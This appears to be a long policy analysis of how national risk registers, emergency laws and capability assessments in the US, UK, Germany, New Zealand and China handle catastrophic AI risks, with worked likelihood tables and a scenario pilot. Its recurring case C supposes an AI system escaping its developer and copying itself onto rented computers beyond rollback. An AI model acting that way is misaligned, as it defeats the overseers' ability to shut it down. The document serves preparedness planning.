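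The argument is persuasive about any single figure for AI, but it does not fully address the statute's requirements. The Act lets the government leave out estimates for particular threats if they are not feasible or credible, but not the cumulative 30-year estimate. RAND's account of its task includes the estimates for particular threats but omits the cumulative one, and its summary gives no combined figure. The team could have published a range of expert views and explained why the experts disagreed, as it did for nuclear war. The range might have been too wide to guide a budget, but Congress could have compared it with the next report. The study does not supply a cumulative estimate, though Homeland Security may have supplied its own.

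A busy reader of a summary table could also easily mistake a missing number for a low one. Willis and colleagues caution that low confidence in an estimate does not mean low probability.

### Where preparedness for AI drops out

The study's table of countermeasures matters more for preparedness than the missing probability. The table lists developing safe systems and pausing development until safety protocols exist as ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely. To interrupt one, it lists human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring after release, and keeping the ability to modify or roll back a system. AI developers and users would have to take most of these steps, and the Act does not bind them. In case C, rolling back the developer's copy would not remove the copies running elsewhere.

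Under response and recovery, the table marks AI "not applicable, given the uncertainty about potential pathways and outcomes". For nuclear war, the same row recommends stockpiling food and medical supplies and arranging for government to continue. Those measures would also help after some AI-caused disasters. People without power for weeks need food whether a missile or an AI agent caused the outage, and the statutory annex rests on this kind of planning. The uncertainty better justifies leaving the entry blank in case C, where the harm has not yet taken a particular form. Even there, officials could decide in advance whom to call and practise making the call.

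Willis and colleagues advise governments to develop plans when adequate evidence supports the risk assessments. Applied strictly to AI, this could mean waiting, since they rate the evidence as poor. But they also recommend adapting plans to uncertainties that research cannot resolve, which supports starting now with measures that would be useful in many scenarios. The second recommendation suits AI better, because good evidence might not be available until the first catastrophe.

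### Criticisms and replies

Early commentary was mostly favourable. In *Global Existential Risks*, Roger Pielke Jr. (2024), a political scientist known for his work on climate policy, called the assessment well done and an excellent starting point. He mainly wanted readers to notice that it had not classed climate change as an existential risk. He described AI as one of six subjects that Congress had requested, but Congress had asked about emerging technologies, and the choice of AI came later.

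Pielke thought the law should require updates every year or two and cover more hazards. Willis and colleagues wrote that the Act had "narrowly identified" the six hazards they assessed, but the Act gives those six as examples and requires a comprehensive list. The study mentions a massive solar storm, which could shut down power grids over a wide area, only to illustrate how to manage risk. A longer list would have cost more and might have made each chapter less thorough, but a brief entry for every plausible threat would have come closer to what Congress ordered.

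Another weak point is that the Act sets no numerical threshold for how large a catastrophe has to be. Willis and colleagues discuss a paper for the UN's disaster-reduction office that puts the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. In the passage on climate that Pielke quotes, it is the death of a quarter of the population, about 2 billion people. An AI-enabled attack that killed 20 million people would meet the first threshold but fall far short of the second, so different assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

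Pielke also praised the study's independence, contrasting RAND's work with a national climate assessment that he considered politically influenced. The study was independent because the department chose to commission RAND. The Act gives the duty to the Secretary, a political appointee, and does not require an outside study next time. Independence also has a drawback, because the government can publish or cite the findings without committing itself to them.

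Another objection is that attention to hypothetical catastrophes draws money and legislation away from existing harms. Willis and colleagues quote the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who argues that AI systems already causing demonstrated harm are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones because they are real. They reply that governments can look for measures that help with both, such as making communities healthier and more resilient. That reply works for much of the relief planning in the annex, but it is less convincing for work specific to loss of control, which would compete with work on existing harms for the time of the few AI experts in government.

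### A ten-year cycle

The Act's requirements to report, develop an annex and hold an exercise were all still in the Code in May 2026. In 2024, Willis and colleagues described their analysis as the foundation for fulfilling the Act's other requirements, which suggests that much of the work on the annex still lay ahead. The public may have no simple way to check progress on the annex, because the enacted text does not require the Secretary to publish it. The after-action report on the exercise goes to Congress and need not be published either.

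If the ten years run from the original deadline, the next risk report is due by 23 December 2033. Each report's forecast covers ten years, about the same as the gap between reports, so no scheduled review would catch a forecast that went wrong early. This matters little for supereruptions, which happen about once every 15,000 years, but it is a serious defect for AI, which can change within months. Even the EU's three-year cycle for national risk summaries is slow for AI.

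Unless Congress amends the Act, the Secretary has no duty under it to report on AI again before the end of 2033. But the Act sets only a latest date for each report, so Homeland Security could send Congress an update at any time, drawing on newer research. For example, RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, the web page of its AI research centre, features a paper of 15 September 2026 on US strategy for artificial superintelligence, dated less than two years after the risk assessment came out.

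## National risk registers and how they filter out AI

The US law requires a catastrophic-risk report once every ten years, but the British government assesses its national risks far more often. Its classified National Security Risk Assessment covers the most serious acute risks, meaning sudden events that need an emergency response. A danger left out of this assessment may never get a plan. The government also publishes a version of the assessment as a national risk register, which ranks serious risks by likelihood and impact. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026.

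### How a risk gets onto the British register

The Cabinet Office and the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describe a process with five main steps:

1. Officials ask experts inside and outside government which risks to include, and a lead department takes ownership of each one.
2. The department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the event once it has ruled out highly unlikely extremes.
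3. It estimates how likely that scenario is within a fixed period.
4. It scores the impact on human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment.
5. Panels of experts, each with an independent chair, challenge the results.

The third step differs for accidents and attacks. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2022 assessment, departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, assessors weigh the attackers' intent and capability against their targets' vulnerability. Both methods must produce a percentage, which officials convert to a score from 1 to 5.

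Accounts of the fixed period differ. Mengesha and colleagues give a two-year horizon, while the Cabinet Office writes of "two to five years". The UK government's 2026 guide gives the current rule as five years for non-malicious risks and two years for malicious ones, the same periods used in the 2022 assessment. The single two-year horizon probably comes from the 2019 assessment. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review of that assessment, explains that a risk then had to be plausible within two years and that departments scored its likelihood over one year.

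The choice of period affects the score. The table converts each band into a yearly likelihood, assuming that the risk stays constant.

| Score | Chance within the period | Yearly likelihood, non-malicious (five years) | Yearly likelihood, malicious (two years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 1 in 2,500 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 |
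| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 40 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 | 1 in 40 to 1 in 7 |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 1 in 18 | Above 1 in 7 |

An accident with a 1 in 60 chance of happening each year has about an 8% chance of happening within five years, so it scores 4. An attack with the same yearly chance has about a 3% chance of happening within two years, so it scores 3.

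### Where AI drops out

Cases A and B involve attackers, so assessors would look only two years ahead. Case C is harder to classify. If nobody intended the AI system to escape, it looks like an accident, and assessors would look five years ahead. But the government uses the shorter period for malicious threats because they can change much more quickly, and AI also changes quickly without an attacker. The method for scoring attacks fits case C poorly too, because intelligence officers have experience judging the intentions of terrorists and foreign states, but not those of software.

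A short horizon is less of a problem if officials revise the assessment often. The 2019 assessment was part of a two-year cycle, but by January 2025 the government had moved to what it calls a dynamic model, with more frequent evaluations, so it can add a danger that is three years away when the danger gets closer. But the Royal Academy of Engineering warned that short assessment periods may not leave enough time to build the capabilities needed to deal with a risk. A government that waited until an AI-designed epidemic was plausible within two years might have too little time to expand vaccine production.

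Mengesha and colleagues also report a likelihood floor, which excludes risks with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000. The 2026 guide mentions no floor, and its lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2%. If the floor still applies, it would admit a supereruption and exclude a three-kilometre asteroid, based on figures in RAND's US assessment. It would exclude an AI catastrophe only if officials were confident that the likelihood was tiny. Mengesha and colleagues point out that some forecasts now put the likelihood of an AI catastrophe well above the floor.

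The need to express likelihood as a percentage is a bigger obstacle. Willis and colleagues declined to give one for AI in the US assessment, and a British department would have the same limited evidence. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that likelihood was especially hard to quantify for malicious threats and for events that had never occurred. An official who expects an expert panel to challenge the figure has a good reason not to propose the scenario.

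However, the method allows for uncertainty. Assessors give each score a confidence rating, and the register can show the uncertainty as lines extending from a risk's position on the chart. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 edition puts the likelihood of a widespread digital outage at 1% to more than 25%. That range touches three of the five bands. If officials can publish such a wide range for an outage, they could do the same for an AI-run attack on the power grid.

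AI has no entry of its own mainly because the government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure that does not by itself require an emergency response. The 2020 register included chronic risks alongside acute ones. The Royal Academy of Engineering advised assessing them through "a separate but linked process", since it is hard to write a worst-case scenario for something that is not a single event. Officials dropped chronic risks from the 2022 assessment. The Cabinet Office acknowledged at the time that AI had both chronic and acute implications, but its examples were misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness, neither of which would normally require an emergency response.

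The UK government now covers AI mainly in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which includes "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)" among its 26 risks. The government considered probability scores less effective for systemic, enduring risks, so the analysis uses published evidence, workshops and scenarios of possible futures, and does not need a percentage likelihood for each risk. But it is a snapshot, and the government plans to replace it only before the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. The analysis is meant to inform long-term policy and does not assign anyone to write an emergency plan.

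The chronic label suits some effects of AI, such as gradual changes in employment, but not a sudden blackout. Climate change is also on the chronic list, but the floods and heatwaves it makes worse have their own entries in the register. The sudden events that AI might cause have entries only if they resemble something already listed, such as a cyberattack or a pandemic.

The government has a partial remedy. At every update, the department responsible for a risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, could contribute to it or make it worse. The health department should therefore consider AI when updating the pandemic entry (case A), and the energy department should do the same for the entry on a national power outage (case B). If they do this properly, plans will account for AI even though it has no entry of its own. This arrangement does not suit case C, because an escaped system is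 not linked to any obvious acute risk until it does something harmful.

The Cabinet Office describes the register as a representative set of risks, useful for planning for the consequences that many emergencies share. That is a good reason not to add an entry for every possible use of AI in a cyberattack, but it does not justify leaving out case C, where the useful work is finding and stopping the system before those consequences occur.

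### AI in the 2026 edition

The UK's 2026 register contains 95 risks, of which 87 stand alone and eight are linked scenarios. Defence Online counts seven additions, including interference in democracy, a "digital resilience failure", and cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water companies and police systems. The government removed an entry on disruption to Russian gas supplies. In its guide, the government says it monitors how AI affects the risks in the register, and gives the example of AI automating cyberattacks and making them faster and easier to launch. The guide lists no loss-of-control scenario among the changes or the most significant risks.

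Several of the changes draw on past events. The digital failure entry draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, the water entry on reported attacks, and the revised power outage entry on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from experience is sensible, but it helps little with an unprecedented event.

The register can still include something unknown. Its pandemic entry covers "disease X", caused by a pathogen nobody has yet identified. The government rates its impact as catastrophic, assumes up to half the population could fall ill, and puts the likelihood at 5–25% over five years. A comparable "system X" entry could describe an unspecified AI system that its developer can no longer stop. Its likelihood would be much harder to estimate than a pandemic's, because epidemiologists can at least count past pandemics.

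In February 2026, an MP asked whether the register's next edition would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 25 February, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the government kept all the register's risks under review and that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk. He did not say whether the next edition would include the scenarios, but he added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which does include them.

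At least one department has therefore considered something like case C. Jarvis did not say how likely or serious the department thinks these scenarios are, or whether anyone has to plan for them. By contrast, officials use the classified national assessment to plan for the most severe risks, and they can prioritise a risk for national exercises if its assessed impact rises substantially. An entry in a departmental register may lead to similar work, but Jarvis's answer contains no evidence that it does. In another written answer the following week, *Artificial Intelligence*, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said that the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including "the possibility of very rapid progress". This suggests that ministers take the subject seriously, but it does not show which emergencies they have planned for.

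### Ranking a risk when nobody knows its likelihood

Governments often compare risks by expected loss, which is an event's likelihood multiplied by the damage it would do. The British register plots likelihood and impact separately, but anyone who uses the chart to set priorities has to combine them somehow. In an invented example covering the next five years, a major flood has a 20% chance of happening and would cost £10 billion, and a national blackout has a 4% chance and would cost £100 billion. An AI-enabled disaster in the same example would cost £300 billion, but expert estimates of its likelihood range from 0.1% to 10%.

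| Event | Likelihood | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 20% | £10 billion | £2 billion |
| Blackout | 4% | £100 billion | £4 billion |
| AI disaster, low estimate | 0.1% | £300 billion | £0.3 billion |
| AI disaster, middle estimate | 1% | £300 billion | £3 billion |
| AI disaster, high estimate | 10% | £300 billion | £30 billion |

The AI disaster ranks last on the low estimate of its likelihood, second on the middle one and first on the high one. It overtakes the flood at a likelihood of about 0.7% and the blackout at about 1.3%, so a reliable ranking would require knowing the likelihood to within a factor of about two. The average of the three estimates is 3.7%, which gives an expected loss of about £11 billion and puts AI first, but averaging does not solve the problem because almost all of that figure comes from the highest estimate.

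The AI disaster could score anything from 1 to 4 on the register's likelihood scale. The impact scale is also a problem, because its top level has no upper limit. In the 2020 register, whose scale the Royal Academy of Engineering reproduces, that level starts at more than 1,000 deaths or more than £10 billion in economic damage. A disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same impact score as one that killed 20 million. Risks with the highest impact score differ in their position on the chart only by likelihood, which is the number officials know least about for AI.

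Officials can sometimes decide what to do without settling the ranking. Suppose a £100 million programme would reduce the damage from the AI disaster by 10%, or £30 billion. It would be worth its cost if the disaster's likelihood were above about 0.33%, which is true on the middle and high estimates but not on the low one. If it also reduced the damage from a blackout by 10%, it would save an average of £400 million from blackouts alone, so it would be worth paying for even if the AI disaster were impossible. Capability-based planning, which starts from what a government must be able to do in many scenarios, relies on this kind of reasoning.

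### The pandemic that Britain planned for

A top ranking on the register does not guarantee a good plan. An influenza pandemic ranked highest from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Officials treated other new diseases as a much smaller danger. In a House of Lords debate in January 2023, Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired a committee on risk planning, recalled hearing that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people in Britain. By then, Covid-19 had killed about 211,000.

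The Covid-19 Inquiry, which had powers to compel evidence, concluded in its Module 1 report on preparedness, published in July 2024, that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's strategy dealt with influenza and concentrated on coping with the effects of the disease, with too little attention to preventing its spread. The plans had not allowed for a disease like Covid-19, which people can pass on before they have symptoms or without ever having them.

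The ranking was therefore reasonable, but the scenario was too narrow. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that the 2019 assessment seemed to assume that preparing for the worst case would also prepare the country for milder, more likely versions. That can work for floods, since a wall that holds back a three-metre flood will also hold back a two-metre one, but it did not work for pandemics because the next disease differed from influenza in how it spread as well as in how many people it killed.

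The government could easily make the same mistake with AI. If it added a single entry describing terrorists using a chatbot to make a pathogen, the resulting plan might depend on surveillance of extremist groups and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. That plan would help little in case C, which has no terrorists or pathogen. A broad entry called "AI catastrophe" would avoid this problem but might leave planners unsure what to prepare.

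The government has widened its approach to pandemics to cover all five routes of transmission, according to the Cabinet Office. In an update for the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government (2025) also promised to begin reviewing the assessment method in late 2025, including how to give alternative scenarios more prominence. It had set up five groups of outside experts to challenge the assessments and planned three more. These changes make it more likely that someone will notice a narrow scenario, but the experts can challenge a scenario effectively only if a department puts one forward.

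### What reviewers recommended for unlikely disasters

In its 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, Arbuthnot's committee criticised officials for comparing likelihood with impact without considering the country's vulnerability, and for paying too little attention to unlikely events with very large impacts. It also called for independent challenge, including a government chief risk officer. The government accepted all but two of the recommendations, at least in principle.

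Arbuthnot's main example was a solar storm as large as the one in 1859. Such a storm could disable the power grid and, with it, water supplies and mobile phones. The government had once rated it a one-in-100-year event. When more than a century passed without one, the government changed the rating to one in 200 years, which he called "an odd approach to probability".

The change is less odd than he suggested, though the evidence for it is weak. If the true yearly likelihood were 1 in 100, the chance of going 150 years without a storm would be 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. If it were 1 in 200, the chance would be about 47%. A quiet period that long therefore fits the lower likelihood about twice as well, but is compatible with either. On the current scale, both likelihoods would get the same score, since both fall between 1% and 5% over five years.

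For AI, a quiet period provides even less evidence. The sun in 1900 was much the same as it is now, but the AI systems of a few years ago were less capable than today's. The lack of a catastrophe from those older systems is weak evidence of what newer ones could do.

Arbuthnot proposed asking instead whether the country would want to be able to survive an unlikely disaster if it happened. The answer is nearly always yes, so the question helps justify preparation but doesn't help much in deciding what to fund first. He recognised that a finance minister would find it hard to take money from schools and hospitals for something that might not happen for 20 years.

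The Royal Academy of Engineering consulted more than 130 people who were responsible for managing risks or used the assessment, and made 13 recommendations. One was that officials should not prioritise risks mainly by likelihood, because they cannot estimate it with confidence for every risk. Another was to set up ways of identifying and assessing emerging risks. The Academy also proposed replacing the chart of likelihood against impact with one of preparedness against impact.

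Under this approach, a department would write several scenarios for each risk and estimate their consequences. It would then assess how prepared the country was for the consequences that many risks share, such as loss of power, and for those specific to the risk. Risks with high impact and low preparedness would get attention first. An AI system that has escaped from its developer would probably belong in that group, and nobody would have to estimate how likely such an escape was.

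A drawback of ranking risks without likelihoods is that a large asteroid would also come near the top, because it would do enormous damage and no country is well prepared for it. The Academy accepted that likelihood remains useful for natural hazards and for risks where a government cannot expand its response quickly. It had tested its approach only on flooding, for which Britain has good data, experienced agencies and an obvious lead department, so AI would be a much harder test. The UK government reported in July 2025 that it had begun work with the Academy on a pilot. Whether that pilot includes a loss-of-control scenario would be a good indication of how widely the method can be applied.

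### Whether a legal duty helps

Section 18 of Germany's civil protection law, the Zivilschutz- und Katastrophenhilfegesetz (ZSKG), requires the federal government to prepare a nationwide risk analysis with the states. The interior ministry must report the results to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, every year from 2010. The section does not name particular hazards, so officials can choose their scenarios.

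Germany's 2012 risk analysis covered a flood and a pandemic. The Robert Koch Institute, the country's public health agency, led the work on the pandemic scenario. In it, travellers bring a new virus from Asia before the authorities realise how dangerous it is. The virus, called "Modi-SARS", is related to the one that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. It spreads through Germany in three waves over three years and kills at least 7.5 million people. Hospitals and surgeries run short of medicines, protective equipment and disinfectant because manufacturers cannot meet the demand. The analysis put the likelihood at once in 100 to 1,000 years, a wider range than most of the British likelihood bands.

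The imagined virus was much deadlier than Covid-19, but otherwise the scenario resembled the events of 2020 far more closely than Britain's influenza plan did. The government reported the scenario to the Bundestag in January 2013, as the law required, but little action followed. German health authorities revised the national pandemic plan in 2016 and 2017, but it remained an influenza plan. When Covid-19 arrived, German hospitals and doctors ran short of masks and protective clothing.

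Section 18 could not have prevented this, because it does not require the government to respond to the analysis, fund anything or show the Bundestag what has changed since the last report. The German states also handle most disaster relief in peacetime, so the federal government could meet its legal duty without placing any new obligation to buy masks on the bodies that would need them.

Germany's duty to assess and report risks still has some value. It led to a detailed public warning seven years before the pandemic, and it prevents the government from quietly giving up the work. Britain, whose system is not set out in law, ranked pandemics highly but prepared for the wrong one, so neither arrangement did well. A duty like Germany's would ensure that officials analysed some risks each year, but they could keep choosing floods and droughts and never analyse AI.

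New Zealand's Public Service Act 2020, as enacted, required the head of each government department to produce a long-term insights briefing at least once every three years. A briefing had to set out medium- and long-term trends, risks and opportunities, with impartial analysis and options for responding. Department heads prepared the briefings independently of ministers, consulted the public on both the subject and the draft, and gave the final briefing to a minister, who had to present it to Parliament.

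This design avoids most of the obstacles to covering AI in the British system. Department heads do not have to estimate a likelihood or limit themselves to the next five years, and they can choose a long-running pressure as readily as a sudden event. Outsiders can also ask for a briefing on AI during public consultation. But the department head makes the final choice, and the government does not have to adopt any of the options. A law that borrowed from both countries could let department heads choose most subjects but require them to publish their reasons for leaving out any risk that outside experts had formally raised, such as the escape of an AI system. This would not guarantee a plan for that risk.

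## Emergency plans and exercises, and which of them include AI

An emergency plan sets out in advance who takes charge, whom they call, what orders they may give and what supplies they will need. A duty to plan normally requires a body to write such a plan and keep it current. A duty to exercise requires the body to test the plan, either in a tabletop exercise, where officials talk through an imagined emergency, or in one that uses real staff and equipment.

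These duties usually don't specify which emergencies to plan for. Regulations under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act require Category 1 responders to include exercises and training in their plans, but a council whose plans cover floods and power cuts can comply by exercising those plans. US law requires an exercise on global catastrophic risk, but that exercise tests the relief annex, so it would not rehearse case C.

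A plan for a named scenario can be very precise. One for pandemic influenza can specify how many doses of an antiviral drug to store and which clinics will hand them out, but the doses are useless if the next virus doesn't respond to the drug. A capability is something a government can do in many scenarios, such as moving patients between hospitals or getting a cloud company to switch off a customer's machines within an hour. Switching off machines would help in case C, and in case B if the attackers were using rented computers. Governments still need plans for when to use these capabilities and who gives the order.

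### China's emergency system

China has brought AI into its general emergency system through several documents with quite different legal force. The foundation is the National People's Congress's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024), in force since 1 November 2024. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents that happen suddenly and "cause or may potentially cause serious social harm". The word "may" makes it easier for the law to cover case C, but the escape would also have to count as one of the four kinds of emergency, most plausibly an accident.

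The law divides the work into four phases. For case C they might run as follows:

1. In prevention and preparedness, the developer tests whether its system can copy itself, and officials agree on whom to call if it does.
2. In monitoring and early warning, a developer or cloud company notices the copying and raises the alarm.
3. In response and rescue, officials trace the copies and have them shut down.
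4. In recovery and reconstruction, investigators check that no copies remain and work out how the system escaped.

China's Emergency Response Law sets general duties, mostly for governments, and does not spell out how to plan for AI emergencies. Wei (2024), in *Emergency Response Law (Revision)*, compares the final text with two earlier drafts. Article 26 requires the State Council, China's cabinet, to write an overall national plan and arrange plans for particular kinds of emergency, while its departments and local governments write their own. Article 28 requires each plan to cover command, warning, response, supplies and recovery. Planners must also revise a plan promptly when an exercise exposes problems, a requirement missing from the 2021 draft. Article 44 requires governments to budget for emergency work, which the US law on catastrophic risk does not.

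Article 35 also places general duties on every organisation, including AI developers. They must regularly identify and assess their hazards, take precautions, and report possible emergencies to the authorities as the rules prescribe. Articles 36 and 37 require specific emergency plans from mines, smelters, builders, handlers of dangerous materials, and operators of public transport and crowded places, but they do not list AI developers. China's Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to have plans for cybersecurity incidents, which would cover an attack on a developer's servers more clearly than an AI system's escape from them.

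In February 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the overall plan that Article 26 calls for, replacing one from 2005. Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》* gives its main text. AI security appears once, in a list of things that local authorities and departments should monitor, along with earthquakes, infectious disease, food safety, unusual financial movements and network data security.

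Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, and write that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. Their reading goes further than the plan's text. The list also includes plant pests, so inclusion is weak evidence of how large a disaster officials have in mind. The plan classifies emergencies in a different passage, which lists cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents as types of accident but does not mention AI. The plan also gives no agency the lead on AI emergencies. The Party's central cyberspace office would be the obvious candidate because it coordinates the response to the three types of digital incident, but in case C officials might first have to agree that an escaped system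 was one of those incidents.

Zhang and colleagues also cite stronger evidence. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China should set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) updated a non-binding governance framework in September 2025 that lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among the risks.

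Officials have to follow the national plan, although it isn't a statute either. Xinhua's text requires the bodies that lead on each plan to hold regular exercises, and provides for action against those who fail to write or exercise plans. It also tells officials to raise the response level decisively for unlikely but extreme events, and to report at once any incident that might grow into a major one, even if it doesn't yet meet the usual threshold. Those two instructions would suit case C well, provided someone had recognised the escape as an emergency.

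TC260's secretariat issued the most detailed document on AI, *Guidelines for Responding to Security Emergencies in Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (China Law & Practice, *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards*, 2025), on 15 September 2025. TC260 had consulted on a draft for only two weeks in December 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*, 2024). The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks (MLex, *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents*, 2025). Severity depends partly on the importance of the affected service and its data, and on the business losses. Zhang and colleagues add that the guidelines define four levels of severity, follow the four phases of the Emergency Response Law,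 and advise automatic monitoring of what users type and what the model produces.

A company does not break the law simply by ignoring practical guidelines from TC260, a standards committee. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025) explains that TC260 wrote them to help implement the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a binding 2023 regulation. A regulator could therefore treat a provider that followed them as having acted responsibly.

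| Document | Who has to act | Where AI comes in | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law, revised 2024 | Governments; all organisations in general terms | Not named in the definition of an emergency | Binding statute |
| National plan, February 2025 | Party committees, governments and departments | "AI security" in the monitoring list | Binding on officials as an instruction from above |
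| Interim Measures, 2023 | Providers of public generative AI services | Whole document | Binding regulation, mainly on checks before release |
| TC260 guidelines, September 2025 | Providers of generative AI services | Whole document | Guidance |

The documents that cover AI most fully deal with services. A system that escaped during internal testing, before the developer offered it to anyone, would fall outside the Interim Measures and fit the guidelines poorly. In Case A, monitoring users' questions might catch the group while it was designing the pathogen. But the categories come from a general standard on cybersecurity incidents, and Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and security failures and address catastrophe less.

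Zhang and colleagues would fill part of the gap by requiring developers of the most capable systems to test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to specific precautions if a system passes a threshold. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework of this type in July 2025, with "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can stop further development or release. Zhang and colleagues compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. It would strengthen the first two phases but leave most of the planning for response and recovery to others.

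### Planning from capabilities

In the 2000s, the United States tried to base national emergency planning on capabilities. The Department of Homeland Security wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, worked out what responders would have to do in each, and combined the results in a Target Capabilities List, published in 2007. A city could then compare its equipment and training with the list without having to guess which disaster would come next.

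Twelve of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this tilted the list towards terrorist threats at the expense of others. If planners value a capability by how many scenarios it helps with, one that is useful only against terrorists can score 12 out of 15, while one that is useful only in natural disasters can score no more than 3. Scoring this way implicitly treats terrorism as four times as likely as natural disasters, even if nobody has estimated the likelihood of either.

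Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the scenarios for staying fixed long after the threats had changed. They suggest including AI planning in the existing Target Capabilities List, but this seems out of date because FEMA replaced the list with a set of "core capabilities" in 2011.

Britain's equivalent, the National Capabilities Assessment, covered all 23 of the government's national response capabilities in 2026 and, for the first time, had a dedicated team challenge the findings. The Cabinet Office says the assessment is internal and that the government is now dealing with the "systemic findings", but the government has not said publicly what they are. A parallel assessment of local resilience forums has covered evacuation, disruption to electricity and gas, cyber incidents, telecoms, chemical and biological incidents, and excess deaths. Work in these areas would help in cases A and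 B, whatever part AI played.

Because Britain's risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, Mengesha and colleagues call the National Capabilities Assessment the only route now open in Britain to preparing for a sudden AI emergency. That route may be narrow. According to the Cabinet Office, the assessment measures preparedness against reasonable worst-case scenarios, so it too may leave out a danger that has no scenario of its own. All 23 capabilities could be ready for floods, pandemics and blackouts without anyone having checked whether the government could find and stop a copied AI system.

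### A pilot for AI emergencies

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues tried out a version of the method designed for AI. They started with four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks. They picked three yes-or-no questions for each kind and looked for a scenario to match every combination of answers, to avoid the American mistake of collecting whichever stories were on people's minds. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether anyone intended the harm, whether access to the AI was concentrated in a few hands, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Three questions give eight combinations, so the four kinds of threat have 32 possible slots. The library contains 28 scenarios by one count in the paper and 29 by another.

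The team then listed 65 capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing an AI model or containing the computers it runs on. For each capability in each scenario, raters answered three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- *Deployable*: could a competent government improvise it in time, without having prepared?
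- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it, because nothing realistic could take its place?

They also scored effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3. Each decision rule then counts the scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions. The "no-regret" rule requires the capability to be applicable and to score at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects. "Decisive-only" requires a 3 for effectiveness, with the same limit on side effects. "Load-bearing" requires the capability to be necessary and at least partly effective.

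An invented example shows how the rules can disagree. Suppose the capability is ordering a cloud company to shut down a customer's machines.

| Scenario | Applicable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped system on rented computers | Yes | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Blackout directed from rented computers | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| Fraud run from machines that hospitals share | Yes | No | 2 | 3 |
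| Engineered outbreak, already spreading | No | – | – | – |

The capability passes the no-regret test in two of the four scenarios, and the decisive-only and load-bearing tests in one. A government mainly worried about case C would buy it first, but one that wanted a capability useful in more scenarios might spend its money elsewhere.

The pilot showed a similar pattern. Under most rules, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. Under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system rose to 32%, the highest score of any capability. Containment was rarely needed but sometimes decided the outcome, while coordination helped a little in almost every scenario.

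The gap between what a scenario required and what a competent government could improvise also varied, from 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power to 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. This is plausible, since governments could adapt existing public health agencies and cybersecurity teams but might have to create new institutions during a loss-of-control or concentration-of-power emergency.

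The finding that the most demanding loss-of-control scenario needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once also affects how a government should spend. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 12 has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all of them work is 0.9¹², or about 28%. Raising one to 100% increases that chance to only about 31%, while raising all 12 to 99% increases it to about 89%. If the team is right that each is indispensable, a government would gain little from one excellent shutdown order and much more from moderate improvements to all 12 capabilities. Biological scenarios had far fewer indispensable capabilities, so improving them one at a time would bring results sooner.

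That condition is very uncertain, because some of the capabilities the team has not yet rated might serve as substitutes, and others might also be indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues call their ratings underpowered and say their effectiveness ratings are informed guesses where no government has ever acted. Another team would have chosen different scenarios. When two scenarios fitted the same slot, this team kept the more severe one, which probably increased the demands.

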